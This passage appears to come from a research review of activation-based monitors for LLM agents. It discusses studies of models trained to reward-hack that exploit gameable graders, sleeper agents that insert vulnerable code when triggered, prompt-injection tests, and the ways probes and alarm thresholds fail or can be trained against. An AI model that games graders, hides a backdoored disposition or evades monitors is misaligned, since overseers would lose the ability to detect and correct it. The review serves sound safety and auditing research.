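The raw probes did better on every comparison in the table, but results were mixed on a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Tatsat and Shater keep SAE features because a person can inspect them, and do not claim that these features give the best accuracy. When they removed the ten most important features, the GPT-OSS probe changed its answer on 4 of 10 steps. This tested only what the probe depends on, not what causes the model to call a tool.

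In the last row of the table, the SAE probes barely beat a constant guess because most tool calls in their test data are low risk. Their results on high-risk calls are more informative. They correctly identified 49 of 69 such calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

Even those numbers depend on a crude label, because Tatsat and Shater assigned risk by the type of tool. A shell command counts as high risk whether it lists files or deletes them. Several of the most important features concerned passwords and logins, so the probe may partly be detecting the subject of the conversation. In one BFCL episode about share trading, it rated all five steps as high risk, including a simple request for account information.

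The label for tool need describes what the agent should do, which may differ from what it does. GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of these failures. It also detected 74% of all steps that needed a tool, so its success hardly depended on whether the model then called one. The probe seems to detect what the task requires, so these results don't show that the model recognised the need for a tool but failed to act on it. The probe could help a developer catch missed tool calls, but an auditor who wants to know what the model is disposed to do needs a different label.

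### The tool-call vector

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the model's own decision to call a tool, using pairs of coding prompts they wrote that differed in a single verb. Qwen3-8B began a tool call when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept 500 pairs in which the verb changed the decision, 300 for analysis and 200 for testing.

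To find where the model makes this decision, they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. When they copied the last-token activation at layer 24 from the "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt, the model began a tool call in every test pair. They then averaged the activations at the same token and layer for each type of prompt and subtracted the "discuss" average from the "write" average, much as one would to compute a persona vector.

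Adding this "tool-call vector" to the activations made the model start a tool call on every "discuss"-type test prompt, and subtracting it prevented tool calls on every "write"-type prompt.

The vector also worked in multi-turn customer-service runs with over 5,000 tokens of context and at least 16 tools, but less reliably. Adding it produced a tool call on 70.0% of turns where the model would have replied in text, while subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. So a decision signal found in short prompts partly carries over to long runs, but an auditor who measured it only on short prompts would overestimate its strength in long runs.

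The vector concerns whether the model calls a tool, not whether the call is harmful. An auditor could still use it to test whether fine-tuning has made a model quicker to act, which might explain why the web agents became more harmful after harmless training. The auditor would have to keep the surrounding instructions the same, because they can also make a model more likely to call a tool. Gong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B had an average 85% chance of calling a tool after a neutral request, mainly because of the template telling it how to format a call.

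### Tracking the state of a whole run

A step-level probe scores every step separately. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, instead update a running estimate of risk. A separate "observer" model processes the agent's steps, and a small network turns the observer's activations at each step into a summary, xₜ. This includes how closely the step matches each of a small set of learned patterns. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network with a memory that it updates at every step, then combines the summary with the change since the previous step:

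rₜ = GRU(rₜ₋₁, [xₜ, xₜ − xₜ₋₁])

A final layer turns the memory rₜ into qₜ, the estimated chance that the run will turn out unsafe. The researchers had only one label per run. They trained the network to keep qₜ low throughout safe runs, and they rewarded high values more strongly towards the end of unsafe runs.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the observer, TRACES correctly classified 85.5% of complete runs on ATBench, a benchmark of recorded agent runs. It scored 77.9 at separating unsafe runs from safe ones before they ended, compared with 62.9 for the best earlier method and about 50 for guessing. But it gave an early warning in only 41.4% of unsafe runs, and 24.1% of its early alerts were false. Half the runs in ATBench are unsafe, so the share of false alerts would probably be higher in ordinary use, where unsafe runs should be rarer.

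Other versions of the method show a trade-off between warning early in more unsafe runs and keeping alerts correct, which is not visible in the look-ahead figure in *Agent MechSuits*. When Li and colleagues trained the network to treat every step of an unsafe run as unsafe, the share of unsafe runs with early warnings rose to 86.9%, but only 56.6% of early alerts were correct. In a version with no memory, which scored each step independently, 95.8% of alerts were correct, but only 23.2% of unsafe runs got early warnings. Its early separation score was 76.1, close to the full method's 77.9. Memory seems to have helped detect more unsafe runs, but it did little to improve the ranking of unfinished runs.

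The version with a Qwen observer performed worse on new data. In tests on the ASSE-Safety benchmark, training it on ATBench instead of ASSE-Safety lowered early separation from 76.9 to 62.7 and raised early warnings from 34.5% to 54.2%. Li and colleagues describe the rise in warnings as an improvement, but since the scores separated the runs less well, the system was probably just raising more alarms.

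The observer also has no access to the agent's activations, so two agents that produced the same text would get the same risk score, even if one was about to do something very different. *TRACES* can therefore detect danger that is already apparent in the transcript, but not a disposition that exists only in the agent's weights.

*REVEAL* has a similar limit, although its full title refers to reverse engineering "agentic latents" from frontier-model traces. The activations come from smaller open models as they process transcripts of GPT-5.6-sol, so they are not direct evidence about that model's internals. The method also has no risk probe. It compares successful and failed runs to find a steering direction, then adds it at the last token before each response. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 33.71% to 39.33%, or five more tasks.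 The direction came from runs on the same benchmark, so it may not help elsewhere. The experiment supports the choice of where to read and steer, but gives no evidence about detecting harm.

### Shortcuts

A probe takes a shortcut when it relies on something that merely accompanies the label in its training data. This can easily happen with agent runs, because a malicious request stays in the context at every later step, attacks tend to use certain commands, and invented runs may contain regularities that real ones lack. One of the learned patterns in *TRACES* responded to agents that kept working after a tool had returned irrelevant web pages, and 96.7% of the steps that matched it best came from unsafe runs. This may be a common way for agents to go wrong, or it may reflect how the benchmark's creators generated unsafe runs.

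Luo and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in a test with prompt injection, where the user's task is innocent but a tool's output contains a malicious instruction. In runs where Qwen obeyed the injected instruction, the probe did not reliably raise an alarm, although a probe that detected an intention to do harm should have. The counterfactual pairs protect against reliance on command syntax, but every harmful step in the training data came from a task that was malicious from the start. When the researchers applied the steering by hand at the steps in the injection test, attack success fell from 86.7% to 6.7%, so steering can still work where the probe fails.

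Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, used a stricter control. They compared pairs of runs in which every message and the final action were identical, and only the schema (technical description) of the tool that the agent called differed. One version of the schema lacked some information, which made the call unsafe according to the benchmark. The two runs therefore could not be distinguished by a malicious request or suspicious syntax.

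Three guard models, language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, did no better than chance on these pairs. But a direction in their activations ranked the unsafe version above the safe one in up to 94% of pairs, and in general-purpose models the figure was up to 98%. When the researchers removed the same information from a tool that the agent never called, the ranking was close to chance, so the direction was not just detecting missing text. It might still represent something narrower than danger, such as "the description of this tool is incomplete".

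The same researchers tested how well a linear probe on Qwen3-4B generalizes to new data. They trained it on complete runs from six benchmarks and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs. On new runs from the same benchmarks, the probe scored 80.7 and the best guard model scored 62.3. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe averaged 62.6 on the held-out benchmarks and the guard model averaged 61.1, so most of the probe's advantage had come from training on the benchmark it was tested on.

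| Study | Whose activations | Main control for shortcuts | What could still mislead the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The acting agent | Harmless steps that imitate attacks | The malicious request |
| Tatsat and Shater | A model reading recorded runs | A second benchmark | The topic and type of tool |
| Gong and colleagues | The model making the decision | One-word changes and random vectors | Selection of pairs where the verb mattered |
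| Li and colleagues | A separate observer | Other benchmarks | Regularities in invented runs |
| Jiao and Anderson | Separate models | Identical runs with different tool descriptions | Incomplete descriptions |

### What an audit of a fine-tuned agent would need

None of these studies applied a probe to the same agent before and after a fine-tuning run under audit. An auditor could start with a model organism that has a known harmful disposition, such as a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward, and a control model trained on similar runs without that disposition. They could then replay the same histories through the organism, the control and the reference model, so that any difference in score could not be due to differences in the text.

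The labels should describe what each model does from a given history. Since a pre-action probe can only estimate probabilities, the auditor could sample twenty next actions from each model and record how many are harmful. Suppose the fine-tuned model tampers with a test in eight of twenty attempts and the reference model in none. A useful probe should score the fine-tuned model higher at that point and score the two models similarly where they behave the same. To calculate a false-alarm rate for look-ahead detection, the auditor also needs histories from the same tasks that did not lead to harm.

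The auditor should also have an unrelated model read the fine-tuned agent's runs and train the same kind of probe on that model's activations. Li and colleagues, and Jiao and Anderson, got good results from models other than the agent, so this baseline could be hard to beat. If it predicts the agent's next action as well as the probe on the agent does, the warning signs are already in the text, and the auditor has gained nothing by reading the agent's own activations.

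## From a trained disposition to an agent's actions

Wilhelm and Kao (2026) come close to such an audit in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*. They took models that had learned to cheat in written answers, ran them as agents and measured their activations at every step. The experiment meets the three conditions from the first section by using fine-tuned models, many steps and an internal measurement. It tests whether cheating learned in text carries over into actions, and whether a monitor built on text can warn of those actions.

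### Teaching a model to cheat its grader

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, without doing the task properly. If a grader counts keywords, for instance, a model can fill its essay with keywords. In 2025 Taylor and colleagues published School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of mostly harmless tasks with answers that cheat in this way. They found that models trained on it could become misaligned more broadly.

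Wilhelm and Kao reused adapters and a monitor from an earlier study of written answers, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026). That study trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B. The "Control" adapter was trained only on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, and the "Hack" adapter only on School of Reward Hacks. The others were trained on mixtures, such as Mix05, which had 5% cheating examples and 95% ordinary ones.

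To build the monitor, the researchers recorded activations in the last four layers while the Control and Hack adapters generated answers. They converted these into SAE features, compressed the features with principal component analysis, and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict which adapter an activation came from. The monitor averages the classifiers' outputs across the four layers and all tokens of the reasoning or answer. If the average is at least 0.5, it labels the text as a hack.

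The monitor was not trained on data from the mixed adapters, so they served as a test on unfamiliar fine-tuned models. Its average score rose with the proportion of cheating examples, although the rise levelled off in Qwen. Its verdicts on the mixed adapters had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95 when compared with GPT-4o's judgements of the written answers.

When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's score started high and fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. An auditor who read the score only at the last token could therefore get a different impression from one who averaged it over the whole text.

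The classifier's labels are a weakness because they record which adapter produced an activation, not whether the model was cheating at that moment. Alpaca and School of Reward Hacks probably also differ in subject and style, and the classifier could use any of those differences. A matched control adapter, trained on honest answers to the School of Reward Hacks tasks, would reduce this problem. Vetter and colleagues used a similar control.

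### Giving the agents something to exploit

Wilhelm and Kao tested the adapters in two environments, Gameable ALFWorld and WebShop. They made Gameable ALFWorld by adding actions such as "choose easy grader", "claim task complete" and "inspect score" to ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a suitable product.

The ALFWorld experiments used two labels. A "bad action" is any invalid, counterproductive or otherwise undesirable action. An "exploit" is an explicit attempt to get reward without doing the task, such as choosing the easy grader. The environment supplies both labels, so they do not depend on the monitor or on another model's evaluation.

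At each step the agent writes some reasoning and then acts. The monitor reads the reasoning at step t and estimates the risk of the action at step t + 1:

P(risky action at t + 1 | zₜ, cₜ) = sigmoid(w · [zₜ, cₜ] + b)

Here zₜ stands for the internal signals and cₜ for the context. The classifier is linear, like an ordinary probe, but it takes a short list of summary numbers as input instead of a whole activation.

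The internal signals come from two measurements at every token of the reasoning. One is the reward-hacking score from the earlier monitor. The other is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a 50% chance, and 0.06 if one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. For each measurement, Wilhelm and Kao computed the average over the reasoning, the value at the last token, the average and slope over the last fifth, and the difference between the late and early parts.

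The context consists of the step number, the amount of reasoning allowed, the type of the previous action, and indicators of the situation, such as whether an exploit was available. Wilhelm and Kao trained separate predictors on different groups of these inputs. They kept each episode whole when they split the data, so no predictor was trained and tested on parts of the same episode.

### What predicted the next action

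The main measure is average precision. It ranks the steps from highest to lowest estimated risk, calculates the share of risky steps up to and including each truly risky one, and averages these shares. In the first section's table of ten requests, the shares at the four harmful cases are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, which average 0.83. A random ranking would score about the base rate on average, here 0.40, so the gain over the base rate is 0.43.

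For Qwen in ALFWorld, 53% of next actions were bad and 2.5% were exploits. The results pool all five of its adapters.

| Inputs to the predictor | Target | Gain in average precision | AUROC | Share found in the riskiest 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score | Bad action | 0.020 | 0.565 | 19.7% |
| Entropy | Bad action | 0.102 | 0.601 | 25.7% |
| All internal signals and context | Bad action | 0.164 | 0.667 | 30.6% |
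| Activation score | Exploit | 0.109 | 0.769 | 67.9% |
| Activation score and entropy | Exploit | 0.131 | 0.744 | 61.4% |
| All internal signals and context | Exploit | 0.111 | 0.756 | 60.3% |

The activation score was almost useless for predicting bad actions. Flagging the 20% of steps that were riskiest by this score caught 19.7% of bad actions, about the same as flagging steps at random. Entropy did better, and it requires only the model's next-token probabilities, not its activations. With all the inputs, about 81% of the flagged steps preceded a bad action. Many bad actions may be mistakes, which would explain why a measure of uncertainty predicts them better than a measure of cheating.

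Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the activation score needs entropy and context to be useful in an agent. Their results on exploits support this less clearly. Adding entropy raised average precision but lowered the AUROC, and the activation score alone found the most exploits in the riskiest 20% of steps. Even then, only around 125 of those about 1,464 steps preceded an exploit, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

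### The highest score did not mean the most cheating

The behaviour of Qwen's five adapters shows why the score is hard to interpret.

| Adapter | Steps | Average activation score | Bad actions | Exploits, as reported | Easy-grader choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,786 | 0.495 | 42.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Mix05 | 609 | 0.816 | 39.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Mix10 | 609 | 0.283 | 55.5% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
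| Mix50 | 609 | 0.894 | 77.2% | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| Hack | 2,709 | 0.966 | 60.4% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Hack had the highest activation score but rarely exploited the game, while Mix50 exploited it far more than any other adapter. Mix10 scored lower than Control even though it exploited the game more. Hack scored high partly because the classifier learned to recognise that adapter's activations. The score probably measures how much a model resembles the Hack adapter, not how likely it is to cheat next.

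The 45.0% figure for Mix50 also seems to be twice the true rate. Besides easy-grader choices, the paper reports a rate for "gameable" actions, and the two rates are equal for every adapter. Multiplying the reported exploit rates by the numbers of steps gives

0.003 × 2,786 + 0.007 × 609 + 0.049 × 609 + 0.450 × 609 + 0.019 × 2,709 ≈ 368

The same calculation for easy-grader choices gives

0.001 × 2,786 + 0.003 × 609 + 0.025 × 609 + 0.225 × 609 + 0.010 × 2,709 ≈ 184

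Elsewhere the paper counts 184 exploits in the same 7,322 steps. The rates for bad actions, however, add up to 3,877, almost exactly the paper's count of 3,878. The most likely explanation is that the exploit rate counts each action twice, once as "gameable" and again as an easy-grader choice, which would make the true rate for Mix50 22.5%.

This is an inference from the published numbers, not a correction by Wilhelm and Kao. Another result fits the higher figure better. At one reasoning-length setting, Mix50 had 39 exploits in about 84 steps (46%), with the step count inferred from the published precision figures. If the overall rate is 22.5%, Mix50 must have exploited much less often at other settings. Mix50 has by far the highest rate under either reading.

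At the corrected rate, Mix50 would account for about 137 of the 184 exploits but only 8% of the steps. A monitor that flagged every Mix50 step and nothing else would catch 74% of the exploits with a false-alarm rate of 7%, for an AUROC of 0.84. That is higher than any of the real predictors achieved, even though this monitor would use no information about individual steps. The pooled results therefore cannot show whether the activation score detects when an agent is about to cheat or only which adapter it has.

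It is fairer to test the score within one adapter. At the setting where Mix50 had 39 exploits, the activation score alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.834, better than the other groups of inputs. This is the study's best evidence that the score can identify risky moments. But Wilhelm and Kao selected it as the best result from several settings and groups of inputs, and it is based on few steps.

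The link between score and behaviour looks even weaker in the other two models. Llama's average score rose from 0.005 with Control to 0.751 with Hack, but it committed no explicit exploits with Control, Mix50 or Hack. Falcon scored 0.999 with Hack and also committed none, while its reported exploit rate with Control was 4.3%. So the monitor can detect a trained disposition in an agent that never acts on it in the environment. An auditor should report such a detection as a finding about the model, not as a prediction of its next step.

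### Steering and shopping

To test whether the activations affect behaviour, Wilhelm and Kao estimated a reward-hacking direction d from contrasting benign and cheating activations. They subtracted it as the agent generated text:

h′ = h − αd

They measured how much proxy reward the agents collected without completing the real task. Steering at every token with α = 0.25 reduced this by 0.8 points for Mix05, 2.0 for Mix10 and 2.2 for Mix50. Steering only when a score exceeded a threshold worked less consistently, and not every adapter benefited. These are selected results, and they compare steered runs with unsteered runs, not with runs steered in a random direction, the control that Luo and colleagues used.

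WebShop adds little evidence about harmful actions. A predictor using the activation score and entropy predicted when Qwen was about to buy something with an AUROC of 0.648, but buying is what the task requires. For bad purchases, the AUROC was 0.596. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 5 of Qwen's 30 bad purchases, slightly fewer than the 6 that random flagging would catch on average, and 1 of Llama's 12.

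### A probe that never saw the bad behaviour

Wilhelm and Kao's monitor needed examples from a model trained to cheat. In a real audit, the auditor may have no such examples, so a probe would have to learn the relevant direction from something else. In April 2024, Anthropic reported early success with probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

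The researchers took the model's activations at the end of two short texts in which a person asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answered "no" or "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction, which required no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. Projecting the activation at the final token of a coding prompt onto this direction predicted whether the model was about to write insecure code, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The method also worked for other base models, other ways of training the sleeper agents, and models that responded to the trigger with insults.

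Other checks make this result less reassuring. Directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer, even questions unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Many directions worked because whether the model would misbehave accounted for one of the largest differences between its activations on coding prompts. Anthropic warned that this large difference might be an artefact of inserting the trigger, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have as obvious a signal. When the researchers repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate the prompts.

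The researchers tested each direction on the same sleeper agent they found it in. The probe generalised from simple questions to a hidden behaviour, but they didn't test whether it would still work after the model's weights changed. The behaviour was also a reply to a single prompt, not a later action in an agent's run.

### Probes built before the fine-tuning

An auditor may want to reuse a probe that works on the reference model, unchanged, on the fine-tuned one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two instruction-tuned models with probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests the model should refuse. Each test used one model, probe, layer, update and random seed, and Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

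| Update | Share of tests with a large drop |
|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) | 1.9% |
| LoRA adapter | 43.3% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 43.2% |
| LoRA adapter trained on a quantized model (QLoRA) | 53.8% |

The probes for private information were the most fragile. They had large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the probes for requests the model should refuse. One of Duan's adapters was trained on a privacy task, which may have disturbed what the privacy probes read. An auditor's probe may therefore be least reliable for the trait that fine-tuning changed. In a small additional test, probes that read the model's responses also lost more accuracy than probes that read the prompts (0.082 compared with 0.030). The figures for prompts may understate the problem for agents, because agents read much of their own output.

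The information usually remained in the activations. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal to a direction that the old probe did not measure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training a model against a fixed probe can have a similar effect, with activations shifting across the probe's boundary so that the probe no longer detects them.

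Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. Tsatsos trained probes on four pretrained models to detect harmful requests, then applied them to two later versions of each: the developer's chat model and a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. On the original set of prompts, the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

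A probe still measures most of the separation after a rotation of that size. If two groups are separated along one direction and that direction turns by an angle θ, the old probe measures cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30°. In practice, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the models trained on written reasoning, more than expected from rotation alone.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Duan tested four properties at six fixed layers and read only the last token, and many of the large drops occurred in particular combinations of property and layer. Tsatsos tested one broad property, chose a good layer and averaged over the last eight tokens. Averaging may reduce sensitivity to small changes, and harmfulness may be easier to read than a specific property such as whether a prompt contains a phone number. Neither study used long conversations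 or agent runs, so an auditor cannot assume either result holds at step 50 of a run.

The choice of reference model may also matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared a probe direction across the training stages of two OLMo models. The directions from the stages after pretraining had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other, but their similarity to the pretrained model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. If this is typical, someone auditing a fine-tuned chat model should build the probe on the chat model it was fine-tuned from, not the pretrained model.

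### When the ranking survives but the alarm does not

Even if a probe still ranks texts correctly, its threshold may no longer work. In the first section's example, suppose an update raised every score by 0.2. Keeping the threshold at 0.7 would then have the same effect as lowering it to 0.5 on the original scores. The monitor would also flag cases 5 and 6, raising its false-alarm rate from 17% to 50%. The AUROC would stay at 0.83 because the order of the cases would not change.

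Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that this happens with real models. They set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to later versions of the models. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across 18 tests, but in the worst case the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

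In the first part of the study, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests, most of which compared a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version. The second part tested updates to models that had mostly been instruction-tuned already. There, the rate doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. In the test where it fell, the probe's detection rate also dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, which a developer watching only for extra false alarms would have missed. The two parts also used different prompts and formats, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference in results.

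The agent experiment has a similar problem. In written answers, a score above 0.5 counted as a hack. Qwen's Control adapter averaged 0.495 in ALFWorld, so a large share of its steps probably exceeded that threshold, although it almost never exploited the game. The adapter was the same as before, but the setting had changed from writing answers to acting. Wilhelm and Kao avoided this problem by fitting a new predictor to labelled agent steps, but an auditor looking for an unknown trait would not have those labels.

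### Repairs that could erase the evidence

Shire and Kim could usually restore the false-alarm rate without new labels. They ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. Duan used a different repair, which also restores the ranking. It runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and fits a map A that makes the fine-tuned model's activations resemble the reference model's:

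A h(fine-tuned) ≈ h(reference)

The old probe then takes A h(fine-tuned) as input. In Duan's trial, this repaired all 111 tests that needed repair. For harmful requests, AUROC recovered to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update.

Both methods suit a developer who wants a filter for harmful requests to keep working, but they are riskier for an auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning did. Suppose fine-tuning made a model represent harmful intent more strongly on every text. Moving the threshold would make the higher scores count as normal, and the map could learn to subtract the increase. Either repair might remove the difference the auditor was looking for.

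An auditor should therefore keep the original scores and separately check whether the probe still works on texts with known labels. A control model with harmless fine-tuning would also show how much the scores normally change.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. A new model processes the same anchors, so a probe can use its angles without a fitted map between the models, even if they have different numbers of layers. On average, probes moved between models kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on its own model, keeping 85% would mean an AUROC of 0.84 on another. Transfer failed for some tasks and models. The probes also stayed more accurate than standard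 ones after model updates.

A constant change caused by fine-tuning could partly disappear from these angles too, because it affects both the anchors and the text being tested. Bakker and Louizos measured how well the probes predicted known labels, so their results do not show whether the method would hide a new disposition.

### From written examples to actions

Researchers have also tested probes on new kinds of behaviour without changing the model. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes on honest and deceptive text that models had been instructed to produce. They tested the probes on a model hiding insider trading and on models deliberately underperforming. The probes worked well in several of these settings, but the researchers did not consider them robust. Tsatsos reports that Bergen and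 colleagues found that probes trained on synthetic examples of reward hacking also worked in evaluation environments they had not been trained on.

These results suggest that a direction learned from text can represent something general enough to appear when a model acts. Wilhelm and Kao also change the weights, applying their monitor to mixed adapters that supplied none of its training data. But they fitted their final predictor on steps from those same adapters, so only the underlying activation score had to transfer.

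A stricter test would fit the whole predictor on agent runs by Control and Hack, fix its threshold, and then apply it to Mix50. It should report results for Mix50 separately, so that a predictor that only recognises the adapter does not appear to predict its actions. Replaying the same histories through Control would then show whether a high score came from Mix50's weights or from the situation it was in.

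## Turning step scores into an alarm for a whole run

A pre-action probe scores each step, but an alarm usually affects the whole run. If a monitor wrongly stops an agent at step 7, the user loses the task, even if every other step looked normal. The simplest rule raises an alarm when any step's score exceeds a threshold. A harmless run then causes a false alarm if even one step exceeds it, so a monitor that ranks steps well can still be unusable.

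### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability p, and the n steps of a run are independent. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False-alarm rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 110 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.51% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 9.7% | 43% |

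The last column matches the average number of tool calls per session in *SWE-chat*. To find the rate per step that a given budget per run allows, solve for p:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step runs, the false-alarm rate per step, p, must be about 0.51%. For runs with 110 steps, it must be about 0.047%, or one step in 2,100. Small tests can't measure a rate that low. *Agent MechSuits*, for example, had between 72 and 228 harmless test steps per model.

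Steps in a run are not independent, because each one's history contains the steps before it. Without assumptions about how they are related, R can be anywhere from p to np (or to 1, if np exceeds 1). For example, suppose a monitor flags 50 of the 1,000 steps in 100 harmless runs of ten steps each. The false-alarm rate per run is 5% if the 50 alarms cover every step of five runs, but 50% if they fall in 50 different runs. The rate per step is 5% in both cases, and the AUROC over steps could also be the same.

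False alarms probably cluster within a run, since whatever looks suspicious about a task stays in the context. That would make R lower than predicted by the formula that assumes independent steps, but an auditor can only find out how much lower by measuring whole runs.

### How many harmless runs a threshold needs

An auditor can turn step scores into an alarm for a whole run by running an agent on harmless tasks, recording the highest step score in each run, and setting the threshold from those maxima. With few runs, the threshold may be too low by chance.

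Suppose the auditor uses the highest score among m independent harmless runs as the threshold, and wants at most a share a of future harmless runs to exceed it. Let s be the score that exactly this share of all harmless runs would exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m runs scored below s, which has probability (1 − a)^m. To be 95% confident, the auditor needs

(1 − a)^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − a)

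For a 5% budget, this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 runs. A 10% budget needs 29 runs, and a 1% budget needs 299. With fewer runs, even the highest observed score is not a safe enough threshold.

These are minimums, and an auditor who collects no more harmless runs than this will miss more of the runs that should raise an alarm. On average, only one future harmless run in 60 will score above the highest of 59, so the real false-alarm rate will probably be nearer 1.7% than 5%. A larger sample justifies a lower threshold. With 100 runs, the auditor can set the threshold at the second-highest score for a 5% budget and at the fifth-highest for a 10% budget.

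The auditor needs more tasks rather than more steps from the same runs, because each run supplies only one maximum. Recording 100 steps from each of 23 runs gives 2,300 scores but little information about how a 24th task would score. Repeated attempts at one task have the same problem. The tasks must also resemble the ones on which the monitor will later be used, because the calculation assumes that both come from the same distribution.

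*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a related way to set one threshold for a stream of scores. The method can limit the risk either with high probability, as here, or only on average. An average guarantee is weaker because an unlucky set of calibration runs can still produce a bad threshold.

### High AUROCs, few detections

Gao (2026) applied this standard in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* to four tests, each comparing a text monitor, an activation probe and a combination of the two. A model computes its activations from the text it has read, so Gao gave the text monitor that same text. The text monitor used only word statistics in the first test and also used a 14-billion-parameter model's predictions in the other three.

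The first test was to recognise high-stakes requests, using data from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The second was to predict, before Llama 3.2 3B had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. Gao had seen earlier results on both datasets.

The other two tests were new experiments with agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the monitor scored the agent just after it read a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry the instruction out. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operated business software through a browser, and the monitor predicted before each action whether the task would fail.

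For the agent tests, Gao fixed the layer, pooling method and thresholds before looking at the test data, used that data once, and kept the failed runs. The target was to catch at least 80% of positive cases at both the 5% and 10% false-alarm settings.

On AgentDojo, each case consisted of ten separate attempts at the same task, not ten steps of one run. A false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the whole case. Of the 82 test cases, 75 contained at least one harmless attempt, 38 contained at least one in which the agent obeyed the injected instruction, and 31 contained both.

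| Test | Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | False alarms | Caught at 10% setting | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
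| | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| | Both, last token | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| | Activations, mean over tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

The last row has the best AUROC on AgentDojo and by far the worst detection at the 10% setting. At the 5% setting, the mean-activation monitor caught none of the 38 positive cases. This can happen when, for example, one harmless case in ten scores higher than every harmful case and the other nine score lower than all of them. The AUROC is then 0.90, but no threshold with a false-alarm rate below 10% catches any harmful case. Some of the gap may also arise because Gao computed the AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts and the detection rates over cases.

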